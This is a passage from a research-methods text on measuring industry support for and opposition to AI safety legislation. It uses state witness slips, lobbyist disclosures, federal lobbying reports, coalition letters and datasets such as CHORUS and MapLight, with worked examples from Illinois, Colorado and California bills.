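Interest groups coach their members in filing witness slips. SHPA's *How to File a Witness Slip* (2026), a guide from an association of supportive-housing providers, tells members to pick "proponent" or "opponent", choose the appearance-only option and make sure they have an organisation's permission before entering its name. IPHA (2026), an Illinois health association, reminds its members that they must file a new slip each time a committee posts the bill. The same opponent can therefore appear in the record several times.

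Committee chairs strongly influence who speaks. In Congress they invite the witnesses, though the minority party may call some of its own. State committees are generally more open, but the chair still divides up the time. At California's SB 53 hearing, for example, each side had two main witnesses. Under such a limit, the count of main speakers is even regardless of the balance of opinion. A codebook should therefore record whether each witness was invited to speak, signed up to speak or only registered a position.

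### Coding testimony by hand

Lists and slips record a side but no demands, so they can't show strength of opposition. For that, coders need a transcript or the written testimony. The coder first divides the transcript by speaker, sets the legislators aside and matches each witness to an organisation. The coder then finds the statement of position and any demands, grades each demand and notes the line that justifies the grade. Answers to legislators' questions need a separate rule, because a witness who opposes a bill in prepared remarks may later tell a senator which single change would satisfy the company.

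NetChoice's testimony on Illinois SB 315 clearly opposes the bill, but the strength of that opposition is hard to code. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models. The trade association's testimony to a House committee, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), is headed "opposition testimony". In it, NetChoice says it supports "thoughtful approaches" to AI governance, then objects to the audit requirement, the timeline, the penalties and several vague terms. On the invented scale from earlier, a coder could give the testimony a 3 (reject the bill) based on its overall position or a 2 (remove a requirement) based on its main complaint.

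Other organisations stated their positions less clearly. TechNet's representative told a committee on 20 May that "we remain concerned" about private actors making subjective safety judgements without national standards, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) wrote to the bill's sponsor to highlight "industry concerns". By contrast, a lobbyist for Anthropic told the Senate Executive Committee that the company supported the bill, and OpenAI stated its support to a news service, according to Moore (2026) in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*.

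If a position must include the word "support" or "oppose", two of these five organisations are supporters, one is an opponent and two have no position. If "concerned" counts as opposition, the last two become opponents. Counting only statements to a committee would exclude the Consumer Technology Association's letter, as well as OpenAI's support unless the company also filed a slip.

Anthropic's support also needs a footnote because the company had helped to shape the bill it supported. WTTW News lists it among those whose requests shaped the amendments, one of which moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028.

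A fuller count would require collecting the slips separately for each version and hearing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Executive Hearing Details* (2026) gives a 13–0 committee vote on the SB 315 amendment but no tally of slips. Its *House Committee Roll Call* (2026) records a 12–0 committee vote on the date shown on NetChoice's testimony. Those votes are weak evidence of how much opposition there had been, because the bill came out of months of closed-door negotiation with the companies.

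The choice of bills also affects how much companies appear to agree. Munis (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing Illinois bills on what should happen when AI causes a catastrophe, but a dataset containing only SB 315 would show the two companies in full agreement.

### How the CHORUS dataset was built

CHORUS applies the same idea to whole legislatures. Hall and colleagues collected about 13 million positions on bills in 17 states. Nearly all date from 1997 to 2022, so the data mostly predate bills on advanced AI.

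In eight of the states, the positions come from disclosures that lobbyists or their clients must file: Colorado, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Wisconsin. In eleven, they come from testimony, witness lists or minutes: Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. Colorado and Montana supply both kinds of record.

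The Massachusetts legislature emailed its data. For every other state, the team wrote a program to download the pages from the legislature's or regulator's website, and kept a copy of each raw page so that another team could reprocess the same material even after a state redesigns its site. The team then wrote parsers, programs that pull the organisation, bill, position and date out of each page.

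Most lobbying records were already in tables, but only five of the testimony states offered structured data. Elsewhere, the parsers had to extract positions from running text, such as Colorado's hearing notes, whose wording varies a good deal. Hall and colleagues excluded some records, including the Florida Senate's appearance records, which exist only as scanned handwriting. Records from Missouri and South Dakota do not distinguish organisations from private individuals. In Illinois, the same organisation may put its name in the business field on one slip and in the representation field on another.

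Organisations misspell and abbreviate their own names and change them after mergers, so the team trained a program to match them. The training data were about 12,000 pairs of names that people had labelled as the same organisation or different ones. The program compared only names that were already fairly similar, and it never matched names containing different numbers, because union locals with different numbers are almost always separate bodies. It was right on 98.7% of 1,000 pairs kept back for testing, but most pairs are easy because the names plainly differ. Its F1 score, which gives no credit for rejecting pairs that don't match, was 92.6%.

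The researchers then hand-checked the matches that the program rated more than 90% likely. They also linked names through three outside databases, which helped match companies that had rebranded. In Massachusetts, this reduced 4,371 names to about 2,670 organisations.

They deliberately preferred missed matches to false ones. In their example, a false match between Acadia Investments and the Acadia Center would create an organisation that appears to lobby on both financial regulation and the environment. A missed match does less damage, but it splits one company's activity between two names and makes the company look less active than it was.

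### What the checks covered

Hall and colleagues checked their data against a random part of each state's records that they collected by hand. They accepted a state's lobbying data when a random set of 100 bills or documents contained no errors. If 3% of a state's items were wrong, a random set of 100 would contain no errors only about one time in twenty, so the true error rate is probably below 3%.

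Work on most testimony parsers stopped once they were 95% accurate, which could leave one row in twenty wrong. Testimony that states supplied in structured form was not checked. This includes testimony from Arizona, the largest source in the dataset, though parsers are least likely to fail when copying from a structured file.

These tests check whether CHORUS matches what the legislature published, not whether the legislature's record was right. If a clerk wrote "opponent" beside a supporter's name, the parser would copy the mistake and still pass. The tests also do not measure agreement between coders, because for most rows no researcher read a text and judged its meaning. The nearest equivalent would be to have two people assign positions from the same Colorado hearing notes and compare their results.

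The dataset codes each position as 1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for "neutral or other", which involves some judgement. This coding drops qualifications such as "with amendments", so two companies that want an identical amendment can receive opposite scores if one lobbyist wrote "support if amended" and the other "oppose unless amended". For safety rules, this probably understates how many organisations wanted a weaker bill, since a company has good reason to present its requests for cuts as support. Researchers who need these qualifications have to consult the state's own records.

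Hall and colleagues also offer some evidence of validity. They used a statistical model to sort Wisconsin's organisations into blocks that took similar sides on similar bills, without using data on each organisation's industry. The finest blocks matched standard industry categories closely, scoring 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, as one would expect if the positions were real. However, such scores tend to be high when there are many small blocks, and here there were 136 for 785 organisations. The analysis also excluded any organisation that had taken a side on fewer than five bills, so it would omit an AI developer that took a position on only a single safety bill.

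### Large numbers from a few places

Arizona and Illinois supply about two-thirds of all positions in CHORUS, based on the counts Hall and colleagues give for each state. In both states people can register a position online without attending a hearing, and many do so as private individuals. An average across all rows is largely an average of these two states, so it is usually better to analyse each state separately.

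One Illinois bill has nearly 90,000 entries across its several versions, more than the roughly 70,000 lobbying positions in the dataset from New Jersey over eight years. The number is good evidence of an organised campaign, but weak evidence of how many organisations cared or how far their demands went. It is not a count of people either, because each new posting calls for a new slip. Anyone measuring industry opposition would want to remove slips from individuals, merge repeated slips from one organisation on the same version of a bill, and report how many rows each step removed.

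### Opposition at hearings, neutrality in lobbying records

Hall and colleagues report that opposition is more common than support in testimony, while lobbying records are more balanced. They suggest that some groups see less political benefit in supporting a bill publicly than in lobbying for it privately. However, their figures for Wisconsin conflict. The table of state totals gives 22,212 positions in support and 50,494 opposed. A chart of the Wisconsin network shows 34,179 in support and 17,327 opposed, but a network drawn from those records can't contain more supporting positions than the records do. Swapping the table's two columns would remove the conflict. If the columns are swapped for every state, support outnumbers opposition in ten of the eleven testimony states, which reverses the finding. Researchers would need to recount the published data before relying on it.

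The finding about neutrality does not depend on those columns. Neutral positions make up between 17% and 67% of lobbying records, depending on the state, but between 0.6% and 14% of testimony. The difference also appears within individual legislatures. In Colorado, 57.5% of lobbying positions are neutral, compared with 7.3% of positions in testimony. In Montana, the figures are 32.8% and 9.3%.

Hall and colleagues think that groups prefer to offer information or negotiate over wording in private, and that lobbyists can record a neutral position to hide a client's real one. Another explanation is that disclosure laws produce an entry for each bill a lobbyist worked on, including bills the client was only watching, whereas few people without a position testify at hearings.

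The paper also argues that lobbyists have little reason to misstate positions in these records, because the websites are so hard to use that few people look at them. This seems to conflict with its suggestion about hidden positions. Perhaps lobbyists seldom lie in the filings but often choose the vaguest label the form allows.

### Which states make lobbyists take a side

Lobbying reports generally state no position, and the main exceptions come from the eight states with lobbying records in CHORUS. Wisconsin publishes the effort and money spent on each bill, which lets researchers compare positions with lobbying effort. Massachusetts records a position at each stage of a bill's progress, while Nebraska's records give no dates for individual positions. Penalties for breaking disclosure rules range from up to $1,000 per violation in New Jersey to possible imprisonment in Massachusetts. Hall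 and colleagues warn that data quality varies with how strictly each state enforces its law.

In the spring of 2026, New York did not require lobbyists to report whether they supported or opposed a bill. A bill then before the legislature, S9557/A9559, would introduce this requirement, according to Reinvent Albany's briefing *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills*. The New York watchdog group cites Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin as models. New York's RAISE Act is one of the first state laws on the most powerful AI models, but the state's lobbying reports don't show which companies opposed it.

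### Counting positions on Colorado's AI law

Lobbyists in Colorado declare in their reports whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill. In 2024 the state passed SB 24-205, which aims to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists 235 declarations on it (*Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They come from about 90 organisations once variant spellings such as "Common Spirit" and "CommonSpirit" are merged. In the table, each organisation counts once, under the most critical position it declared.

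| Declared position | Declarations | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 30 | 15 |
| Amending | 123 | 48 |
| Monitoring | 79 | 23 |
| Supporting | 1 | 1 |
| None given (state departments) | 2 | 2 |

Counting declarations gives extra weight to organisations with more lobbyists. The South Metro Denver Chamber accounts for five of the 30 opposing declarations because it had a firm and four named individuals working for it. Meta has seven declarations on the bill, six monitoring and one amending. Amazon also appears under both labels, so a researcher needs a rule for choosing one label for each company.

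Most of the 15 opponents were chambers of commerce and trade associations, but four were unions, which may well have opposed the bill for different reasons. No major AI developer declared opposition. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce declared their position as "amending", and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the record.

The measured level of opposition depends almost entirely on how "amending" is coded. If it counts as neutral, 17% of the organisations opposed the bill at some point, compared with 71% if it counts as opposition. Under the CHORUS rule, it would probably be neutral, since "amending" is neither support nor opposition.

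A declared position of "amending" can cover a wide range of demands. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had all declared "amending" on SB 24-205, and after it passed they jointly proposed changes in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). One change would have narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, the harm the law exists to prevent, to violations of existing anti-discrimination law. On a scale of strength, this proposal is much closer to removing a requirement than to adjusting the wording.

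Lobbyists do sometimes declare outright opposition. Comcast and the Colorado Competitive Council, a business group, listed their position as "amending" in 2024, but both declared opposition to a 2025 bill on AI and public safety, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025).

The dates only partly show how positions changed. AFT Colorado, a teachers' union, went from opposing to amending on 6 May 2024, two days after a House committee had amended the bill, and a Teamsters local went from opposing to monitoring on 8 May. But one lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, has separate entries for opposing, amending and monitoring that all end on 30 June. The start dates suggest that the federation gradually softened its position, but the end dates imply that it held all three positions at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's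 opposition starts on 24 May, a week after the governor had signed the bill.

Colorado replaced much of the law in 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower measure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the staff record of the bill's first committee hearing, lists 23 witnesses: 12 in support, 10 who testified "to amend" the bill, one neutral and none opposed. Two organisations sent two supporting witnesses each, so the 12 witnesses represented fewer than 12 separate supporters.

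The lack of opponents is probably partly due to how the bill was made. A task force appointed by the governor negotiated it behind closed doors, and the committee approved it four days after its introduction, according to Westword (2026). Unhappy organisations had already had a chance to bargain, or had very little time to prepare.

The ten witnesses who wanted amendments included the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a union and Consumer Reports, a consumer group that had been the only declared supporter of the 2024 bill. Consumer Reports and the Chamber probably wanted different changes. A coder would have to listen to the hearing or read the written testimony to find out whether each wanted to strengthen or weaken the bill.

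## Federal lobbying reports and spending

State records often show which side an organisation took, but the main public record of federal lobbying reports spending without the organisation's position. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists and the organisations that employ them send Congress quarterly reports that anyone can download. Researchers like these reports because every industry uses the same form.

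### Who has to file

The Act defines a lobbyist narrowly. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) of the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, who receive the reports, gives the test. A lobbyist is someone who, for pay, contacts senior federal officials, members of Congress or congressional staff more than once on a client's behalf, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying, including research and preparation, over a three-month period.

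A company that employs an in-house lobbyist must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025 and are adjusted for inflation every four years.

The time test can exempt people who spend far more than these amounts. In one example from the guidance, two lawyers at a law firm work for the same client. One contacts officials but spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25% of his on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

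Many large companies never appear in the reports. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, looked up 836 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, at some point between 2008 and mid-2025. They found that 651 had filed at least one report and 185 (22%) had filed none. Under the guidance, a company whose employees all stay under the 20% limit can spend more than $16,000 without filing, which undercuts the paper's inference that the 185 spent no more than the registration thresholds. Others may have lobbied only through a trade association, which files under its own name. A company with no reports may therefore still have lobbied, and the Act does not cover some kinds of contact at all.

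The 651 also include companies that filed once in 17 years, so the number missing from any single quarter is probably well above 185.

### One report, field by field

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter, which the company filed on 20 April, is a typical example from an AI developer.

| Line | Field | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Income (for lobbying firms) | Blank |
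| 13 | Expenses (for organisations with their own lobbyists) | $1,560,000 |
| 14 | Accounting method | A |
| 15 | General issue codes | Computer industry, science and technology, defence |
| 16 | Specific issues | 16 entries under the first code, the same 16 under the second, 11 of them under the third |
| 17 | Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office |
| 18 | Lobbyists | Seven people, the same for all three codes |
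| 19 | Interests of foreign entities | Blank |

The expenses on line 13 cover salaries, overhead, fees to outside lobbying firms and the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. The company makes a good-faith estimate and rounds it to the nearest $10,000. Rounding hardly affects a total of $1.56 million, but a lobbying firm that earned $5,700 from a client would report $10,000.

Method A on line 14 means Anthropic used the Act's definition of lobbying, which excludes lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators. Companies may instead use a tax-law definition (method C), which includes both, and they may not subtract those costs. This is a serious problem for AI because some of the most contested safety bills, such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, were state bills. A company that fought SB 53 would include the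 cost in its federal total under method C but not under method A. Researchers should check line 14 before comparing two companies' totals.

Line 18 of the lobbying report includes the government jobs that new lobbyists held in the previous 20 years. One of Anthropic's three new lobbyists was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Executives who meet officials but spend less than 20% of their time lobbying are not listed, although the company must include the cost of their lobbying in the total it reports.

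Line 16 lists what the lobbyists discussed. Some entries are broad, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Others name a bill, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, with the note "matters related to export controls and model distillation". (Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.) The form has no field for the filer's position, and "matters related to" does not imply one.

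Other companies write much less. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), lists only four topics under the computer industry code: AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright. When lobbying concerns a bill, the guidance requires the bill number and further detail. So either OpenAI's lobbyists discussed no particular bill under that heading or the entry is incomplete, and readers can't tell which.

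### Dividing the total among issues

Each report gives one total for all the issues it lists, so a researcher has to estimate how much of it a company spent on AI. Suppose a bank reports $900,000 for a quarter and lists six issues, including AI. If the researcher divides the total equally among the issues, the estimate is $150,000. If the researcher counts the full total of any report that mentions AI, the estimate is $900,000. The actual amount could be a few hundred dollars, if AI came up in one phone call, or nearly the whole total.

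The choice also affects how companies rank. Suppose a start-up spent $300,000 in the same quarter and lobbied only on AI. Its AI spending would be twice the bank's with equal shares, but a third of the bank's when whole reports count.

congress.wiki, a website that compiles lobbying data, divides each filing's amount equally among its issues, although filers do not report how much they spent on each. Anthropic's first two reports of 2026 show how this can mislead. In the first quarter, the company spent $1.56 million and used three issue codes, so each code's share is $520,000. In the second quarter, it spent $1.97 million, but Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter lists seven codes, so each share is about $281,000. A study that used the computer industry code to measure AI lobbying would record a 46% fall, even though the company's total spending rose by 26% and nearly every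 entry in both reports concerned AI.

Anthropic's first report already contained an entry on AI in health care, which the company had filed under the computer and science codes. In the second quarter it added a health code as well. The same study would count this as a rise in Anthropic's health lobbying from nothing to $281,000.

Dividing a report's spending equally among its entries instead of its codes avoids some of this but gives very different sums. Anthropic's first report has 16 different entries, and the one closest to safety rules covers AI legislation, regulations and standards. An equal share for that entry is $97,500, compared with $1.56 million for the whole report.

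Researchers can calculate their results under both rules and trust only the findings that hold under both. They can also count how many organisations named a bill instead of dividing the money. This answers a narrower question, but the count comes directly from the reports.

### Keyword errors

Researchers usually find the relevant reports by searching line 16 for keywords. In *Feeling the Elephant*, a 2026 analysis of AI filings in the current Congress, cainhillier had trouble with the keyword "preemption", which means that federal law overrides state law. Preemption of state AI rules became a prominent issue only in mid-2025, and nearly all the earlier matches concerned financial institutions. Anyone who charted the matches without reading them would have mistaken lobbying on bank regulation for a campaign against state AI laws.

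The word "safety" is also ambiguous, because technology companies lobby both on protecting children from harmful content and on the risks of AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. In the issue entries of Anthropic's reports for the first two quarters of 2026, the word appears only in the name of a package of bills on children's online safety. A search for "safety" would therefore find Anthropic only because of child protection. A search for "preemption" would not find it, and the reports do not show whether it lobbied on preemption under its general entry for AI legislation.

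Adding more keywords finds more relevant reports but also many more irrelevant ones. One late-2024 report that cainhillier examined shows that Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000. One long entry in it lists AI alongside cloud computing, privacy and government surveillance. Two other entries, on antitrust and on patent bills, did not match the search, although cainhillier thinks both were almost certainly relevant to AI. Including every filing that mentions antitrust would have overwhelmed the results with irrelevant ones.

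Requiring "artificial intelligence" and "preemption" in the same entry would remove most of the reports about banks but would still miss companies that write only general entries. Whatever terms they choose, researchers should read a random sample of the matches and publish the share that were about the topic. They should also read some unmatched reports from companies likely to have lobbied on the topic, to estimate how many relevant reports the search missed.

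### How accurate the reports are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. The latest audit, GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), covers a random sample of 101 reports for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Auditors interviewed the filers and asked for supporting documents.

GAO estimates that filers could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports. In about 2% of those, the documented amount differed from the reported one by $10,000 or more. Filers could document all the relevant issue codes for 87% of reports and all the individual lobbyists for 80%. They may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's previous government job in about 22% of reports. Because the sample is small, most of these estimates could be off by up to 10 percentage points.

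The audit suggests that the dollar totals usually match the filers' own records. But the audited items do not include the specific issues on line 16, the text that researchers search and the data that studies of AI rules most need. The law also does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered but didn't, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place. This year GAO corrected its own estimates for 2016 to 2024, which had understated compliance on some items by up to 11 percentage points.

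Filers who leave something out seem to face little risk of enforcement action. The US attorney's office in Washington, which enforces the Act, told GAO that it had taken no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025. It had received 12,391 referrals about missing reports of various kinds for filing years 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had filed in about 46% of those cases by December 2025.

### Counts of AI lobbyists and spending

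Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations. Together they spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying from January to June 2026, 10% more than in the same months of 2025. The article's subheading gives this sum as spending for April to June alone, but its figures for those months add up to only about half of it. In the second quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, its highest quarterly total so far.

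Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives lower figures for Google ($3.57 million) and Microsoft ($2.69 million) in the same quarter. The two sources agree on Meta and OpenAI, so they probably added up different sets of filings for the others. Subsidiaries can file separately, and a total for Alphabet may include reports that a total for Google leaves out. Adding outside lobbying firms' reported fees to a company's own expenses would also raise the total, but it would count the fees twice because the company's expenses already include them. Adding trade associations' spending to their members' totals double-counts a smaller amount, since those totals include part of the members' dues.

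Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta again spent the most of any large technology company in the third quarter, $5.9 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports a spike in major AI companies' lobbying spending that quarter, when they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Some of the recent growth may reflect the political calendar. Conway and colleagues found that large firms' lobbying spending rises in the first year after a presidential inauguration, levels off until the midterm elections and then slowly declines.

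The number of lobbyists is also rising. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and 324 in the second, according to Issue One. Alphabet accounts for the increase, having gone from 88 to 111 while the other five companies together fell from 219 to 213. These figures include people who lobby on any subject, from taxes to children's online safety, so they are not counts of AI lobbyists.

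Estimates for AI alone depend on which lobbying is counted as AI-related. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, up 38% from a year earlier.

In an older and much-cited report for the consumer group Public Citizen, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) counted 3,410 lobbyists on AI-related issues in 2023, up 120% from 2022. That figure counts a person once for each client, and the number of different people was 2,136. They also cite OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, as finding that organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying across all issues. This is a whole-report count, like the bank's $900,000. Comparing it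 with Bloomberg Government's $130 million would wrongly suggest that AI lobbying had shrunk by 86% in two years, because the two figures measure different things.

### Spending on both sides

Totals like these combine the spending of companies that want different things. A total for export controls, for example, would add Anthropic's spending to that of Nvidia, whose trade association opposed the chip-export bills that Anthropic supported.

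Campaign money can reveal more than lobbying totals about whether a company supports or opposes safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. The group's opponents include Leading the Future, a political action committee that planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation. Anthropic's gift is more than ten times what it spent on lobbying in its record quarter, yet it does not appear in the company's quarterly lobbying total. The gift shows only a general preference, and the company could still oppose a particular safety bill.

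Lobbying expenses measure how much effort a company puts into lobbying on an issue, but only roughly when a report covers several issues. To treat them as opposition, a researcher has to learn the company's position from another source, such as testimony or a letter, or try to infer it from the wording of the reports.

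## Coalition letters and public statements

Letters usually state the position that federal lobbying reports leave out, and a joint letter states it for many organisations at once. On 6 September 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other associations asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, and he did so later that month. A researcher codes such a letter by entering one row, with the letter's position, for each organisation listed at the end. This letter produces 14 rows, all coded as opposed and graded 3 on the invented scale because the signatories wanted the whole bill rejected.

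Two coders will almost never disagree that the letter opposes the bill, since the signers put "REQUEST FOR VETO" in the subject line. Interpreting the number 14 is harder.

### Counting signatures

The September letter came late in a long campaign. In March, CalChamber had sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a letter from eight associations. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote alone on 6 August. On 30 August two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), sent Newsom their own veto request. The four letters carry 25 signatures from 17 different organisations. Six of the eight March signers signed again in September, for example, and NVCA signed the September letter as well as its own.

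The correct count of organisations opposing the bill is 17. Repeat signatures are some evidence of effort, so a dataset should record them in a separate column, along with the date of each letter.

Copies of one letter can also inflate the count. Another group, describing itself as ideologically diverse, asked for a veto in August. NetChoice (2024) dated its copy "August 2024". The R Street Institute's copy, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), is dated 27 August, and its headline is milder than the letter, which urged a veto outright. A team that identified letters by date and title would count this one twice and might grade the two copies differently. Comparing the first paragraphs would reveal the duplicate.

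Other documents lead to undercounting. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a one-page appeal to legislators before a vote, lists the chamber and "above organizations" as opponents. If those organizations appear only as logos, a program that reads the text will find a single opponent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised the opposition to SB 1047 as the Chamber of Progress and "a coalition of industry associations". A coder could count this as two opponents, or as nine if the coalition was the eight associations that had written to the committee in March.

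### What a signature is worth

Companies can be counted more than once through their associations. Google sent Senator Wiener its own letter about SB 1047, and it also belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which signed in March and September. Local and state chambers of commerce also share many members. Researchers can avoid double counting by tallying associations and companies separately or by leaving out the associations' members. Counting every member as an opponent can badly overstate opposition. SIIA and CTA wrote that they represented "thousands of companies", few of which can have read the bill. Some may even have disagreed with the letter, as Anthropic did with its association's letter on chip exports.

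Signing a coalition letter takes little work. One CalChamber policy advocate, Ronak Daylami, signed the September letter "on behalf of" all 14 organisations, which included the California Land Title Association and a group for women business owners. The letter does not show whether these two did more than agree to the use of their names. NVCA did more, because it had argued the case for start-ups and their investors in its own letter a month earlier. A codebook can record this difference by marking each organisation as a signer, the lead signer or the author of a separate letter.

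Coalition leaders also have a reason to recruit signatories. In the September letter, they told Newsom that the opponents were the widest range of stakeholders ever to unite against an AI bill. A high number of signatories may therefore reflect a well-run campaign as much as broad concern.

Readers usually can't tell who wrote a coalition letter, but the CalChamber letters contain some clues. The March letter ends with the initials "RD:ldl", which by old office custom would mean that Daylami wrote it and somebody else typed it. Some of its phrases reappear in the September letter, including a complaint that judging models by size makes the bill both too broad and too narrow. CalChamber therefore probably drafted both letters, though member companies may have supplied the arguments. Who drafted a letter matters most when coding strength of opposition. All 14 signers get a 3, but that grade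 describes the drafter's demand, and some signers might have settled for less.

Researchers who read a missing name as neutrality will undercount opposition. No AI developer signed the September letter, but OpenAI had sent its own opposing letter 16 days earlier. SIIA signed in March but not in September, and had asked for a veto in a separate letter the week before the September one. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association also signed only in March, and may have changed its mind or missed the request to sign. The right code for all of these in the September letter is "missing", and a zero would be wrong for at least OpenAI and SIIA.

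### Research on who signs together

Organisations also send federal agencies joint letters as comments on proposed rules, and the political scientist Maraam Dwidar has used these to study coalitions. An early paper, *Interacting interests*, starts from a random sample of 40 US interest groups and gathers every comment they submitted between 1998 and 2015. Comments with several submitters show which organisations work together, how often and on which subjects.

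Sampling by group shows all of each sampled group's partners, but it overrepresents large coalitions. If the sample contained one in every hundred active groups, a comment from two groups would have about a 2% chance of including a sampled group, while a comment from 50 groups would have about a 39% chance. Describing the typical coalition from such a sample would therefore require giving large coalitions less weight.

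The researcher also has to match organisations' names across comments, as the CHORUS team did across bills. A false match is especially harmful here because it records a partnership between groups that never worked together.

Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed co-signed comments on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that mixed different types of organisation, but showed no such preference for coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. If legislators behave like agencies, which is uncertain, a letter from 14 business associations may carry less weight than one from five signers of different kinds. Researchers should therefore code the type of each signer as well as counting names. However, the finding may instead reflect the content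 of the recommendations, since one that a hospital, a union and a manufacturer can all sign may be easier for an agency to accept.

### MapLight's 130,707 positions

MapLight, a nonprofit that studies money in US politics, has applied this kind of coding to Congress. Its staff search open letters, organisations' websites, news stories and hearing testimony for organisations that publicly support or oppose a bill. *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org* (Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson, 2020) examines the resulting dataset, which by May 2019 contained 130,707 positions taken by 16,555 organisations on 9,979 bills between 2005 and 2018.

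Each row of MapLight's data gives an organisation, its line of business, a bill and the side the organisation took, with a citation to the source and its date, so users can check any row they doubt. These checks matter because Lorenz and colleagues focus on which bills MapLight covers and report no agreement score for the staff who assigned the sides.

MapLight's main advantage over federal lobbying reports is that every record shows which side the organisation took. It also includes organisations that never register to lobby, which makes the two sources hard to combine. Researchers could find lobbying reports for only about 57% of the 2,646 organisations with the most recorded positions. A study that needed both position and lobbying effort would lose more than two-fifths of even these organisations.

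About 74% of the positions (96,794) support a bill and the other 33,913 oppose one. This could mean that MapLight's sources miss opponents, since supporters have more reason to publicise themselves. Lorenz and colleagues think the balance is probably realistic, because members of Congress voted yes about three-quarters of the time on the same bills, and groups that like existing law tend to save their effort until a bill has a real chance of passing. If they are right, a new safety bill with hardly any recorded opponents may have many who will act only once it looks likely to pass.

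Two limits of MapLight's data would matter especially for AI bills. MapLight keeps only an organisation's latest published position on a bill number, even if Congress has since rewritten the bill. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, was passed under the number of a House bill about home ownership for military families, so an organisation that endorsed the housing bill and took no later position would appear to support health reform. MapLight also covers very large bills poorly. Defence companies account for only 357 positions because they lobby on parts of spending bills and rarely take a side on the whole bill. Companies that lobby on an AI provision in the annual defence bill would be just as hard to find.

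### The bills MapLight misses

MapLight lists positions on fewer than 20% of the bills introduced during the period it covers. In 2015–2016, the two-year Congress it covered best, it listed positions on only a quarter of the bills that died in committee. Coverage reached 80 to 100% for bills that got further, depending on the year and stage, although it was lower for those that became law.

MapLight deliberately skips commemorative bills, such as those for postage stamps. Lorenz and colleagues used a statistical model to examine which bills appear in the data, and found that coverage was also more likely for recent bills, Senate bills, bills with many cosponsors and bills whose sponsors were liberal, ideologically extreme, in the majority party or on the relevant committee. Some gaps in coverage result from MapLight's choices, and some arise because organisations take no public position on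 many bills. Others are what the paper calls "false non-positions", where a group took a side and MapLight missed it.

This selection makes industry opposition harder to study because MapLight is least likely to cover safety bills that companies kill in committee, where their opposition has succeeded completely.

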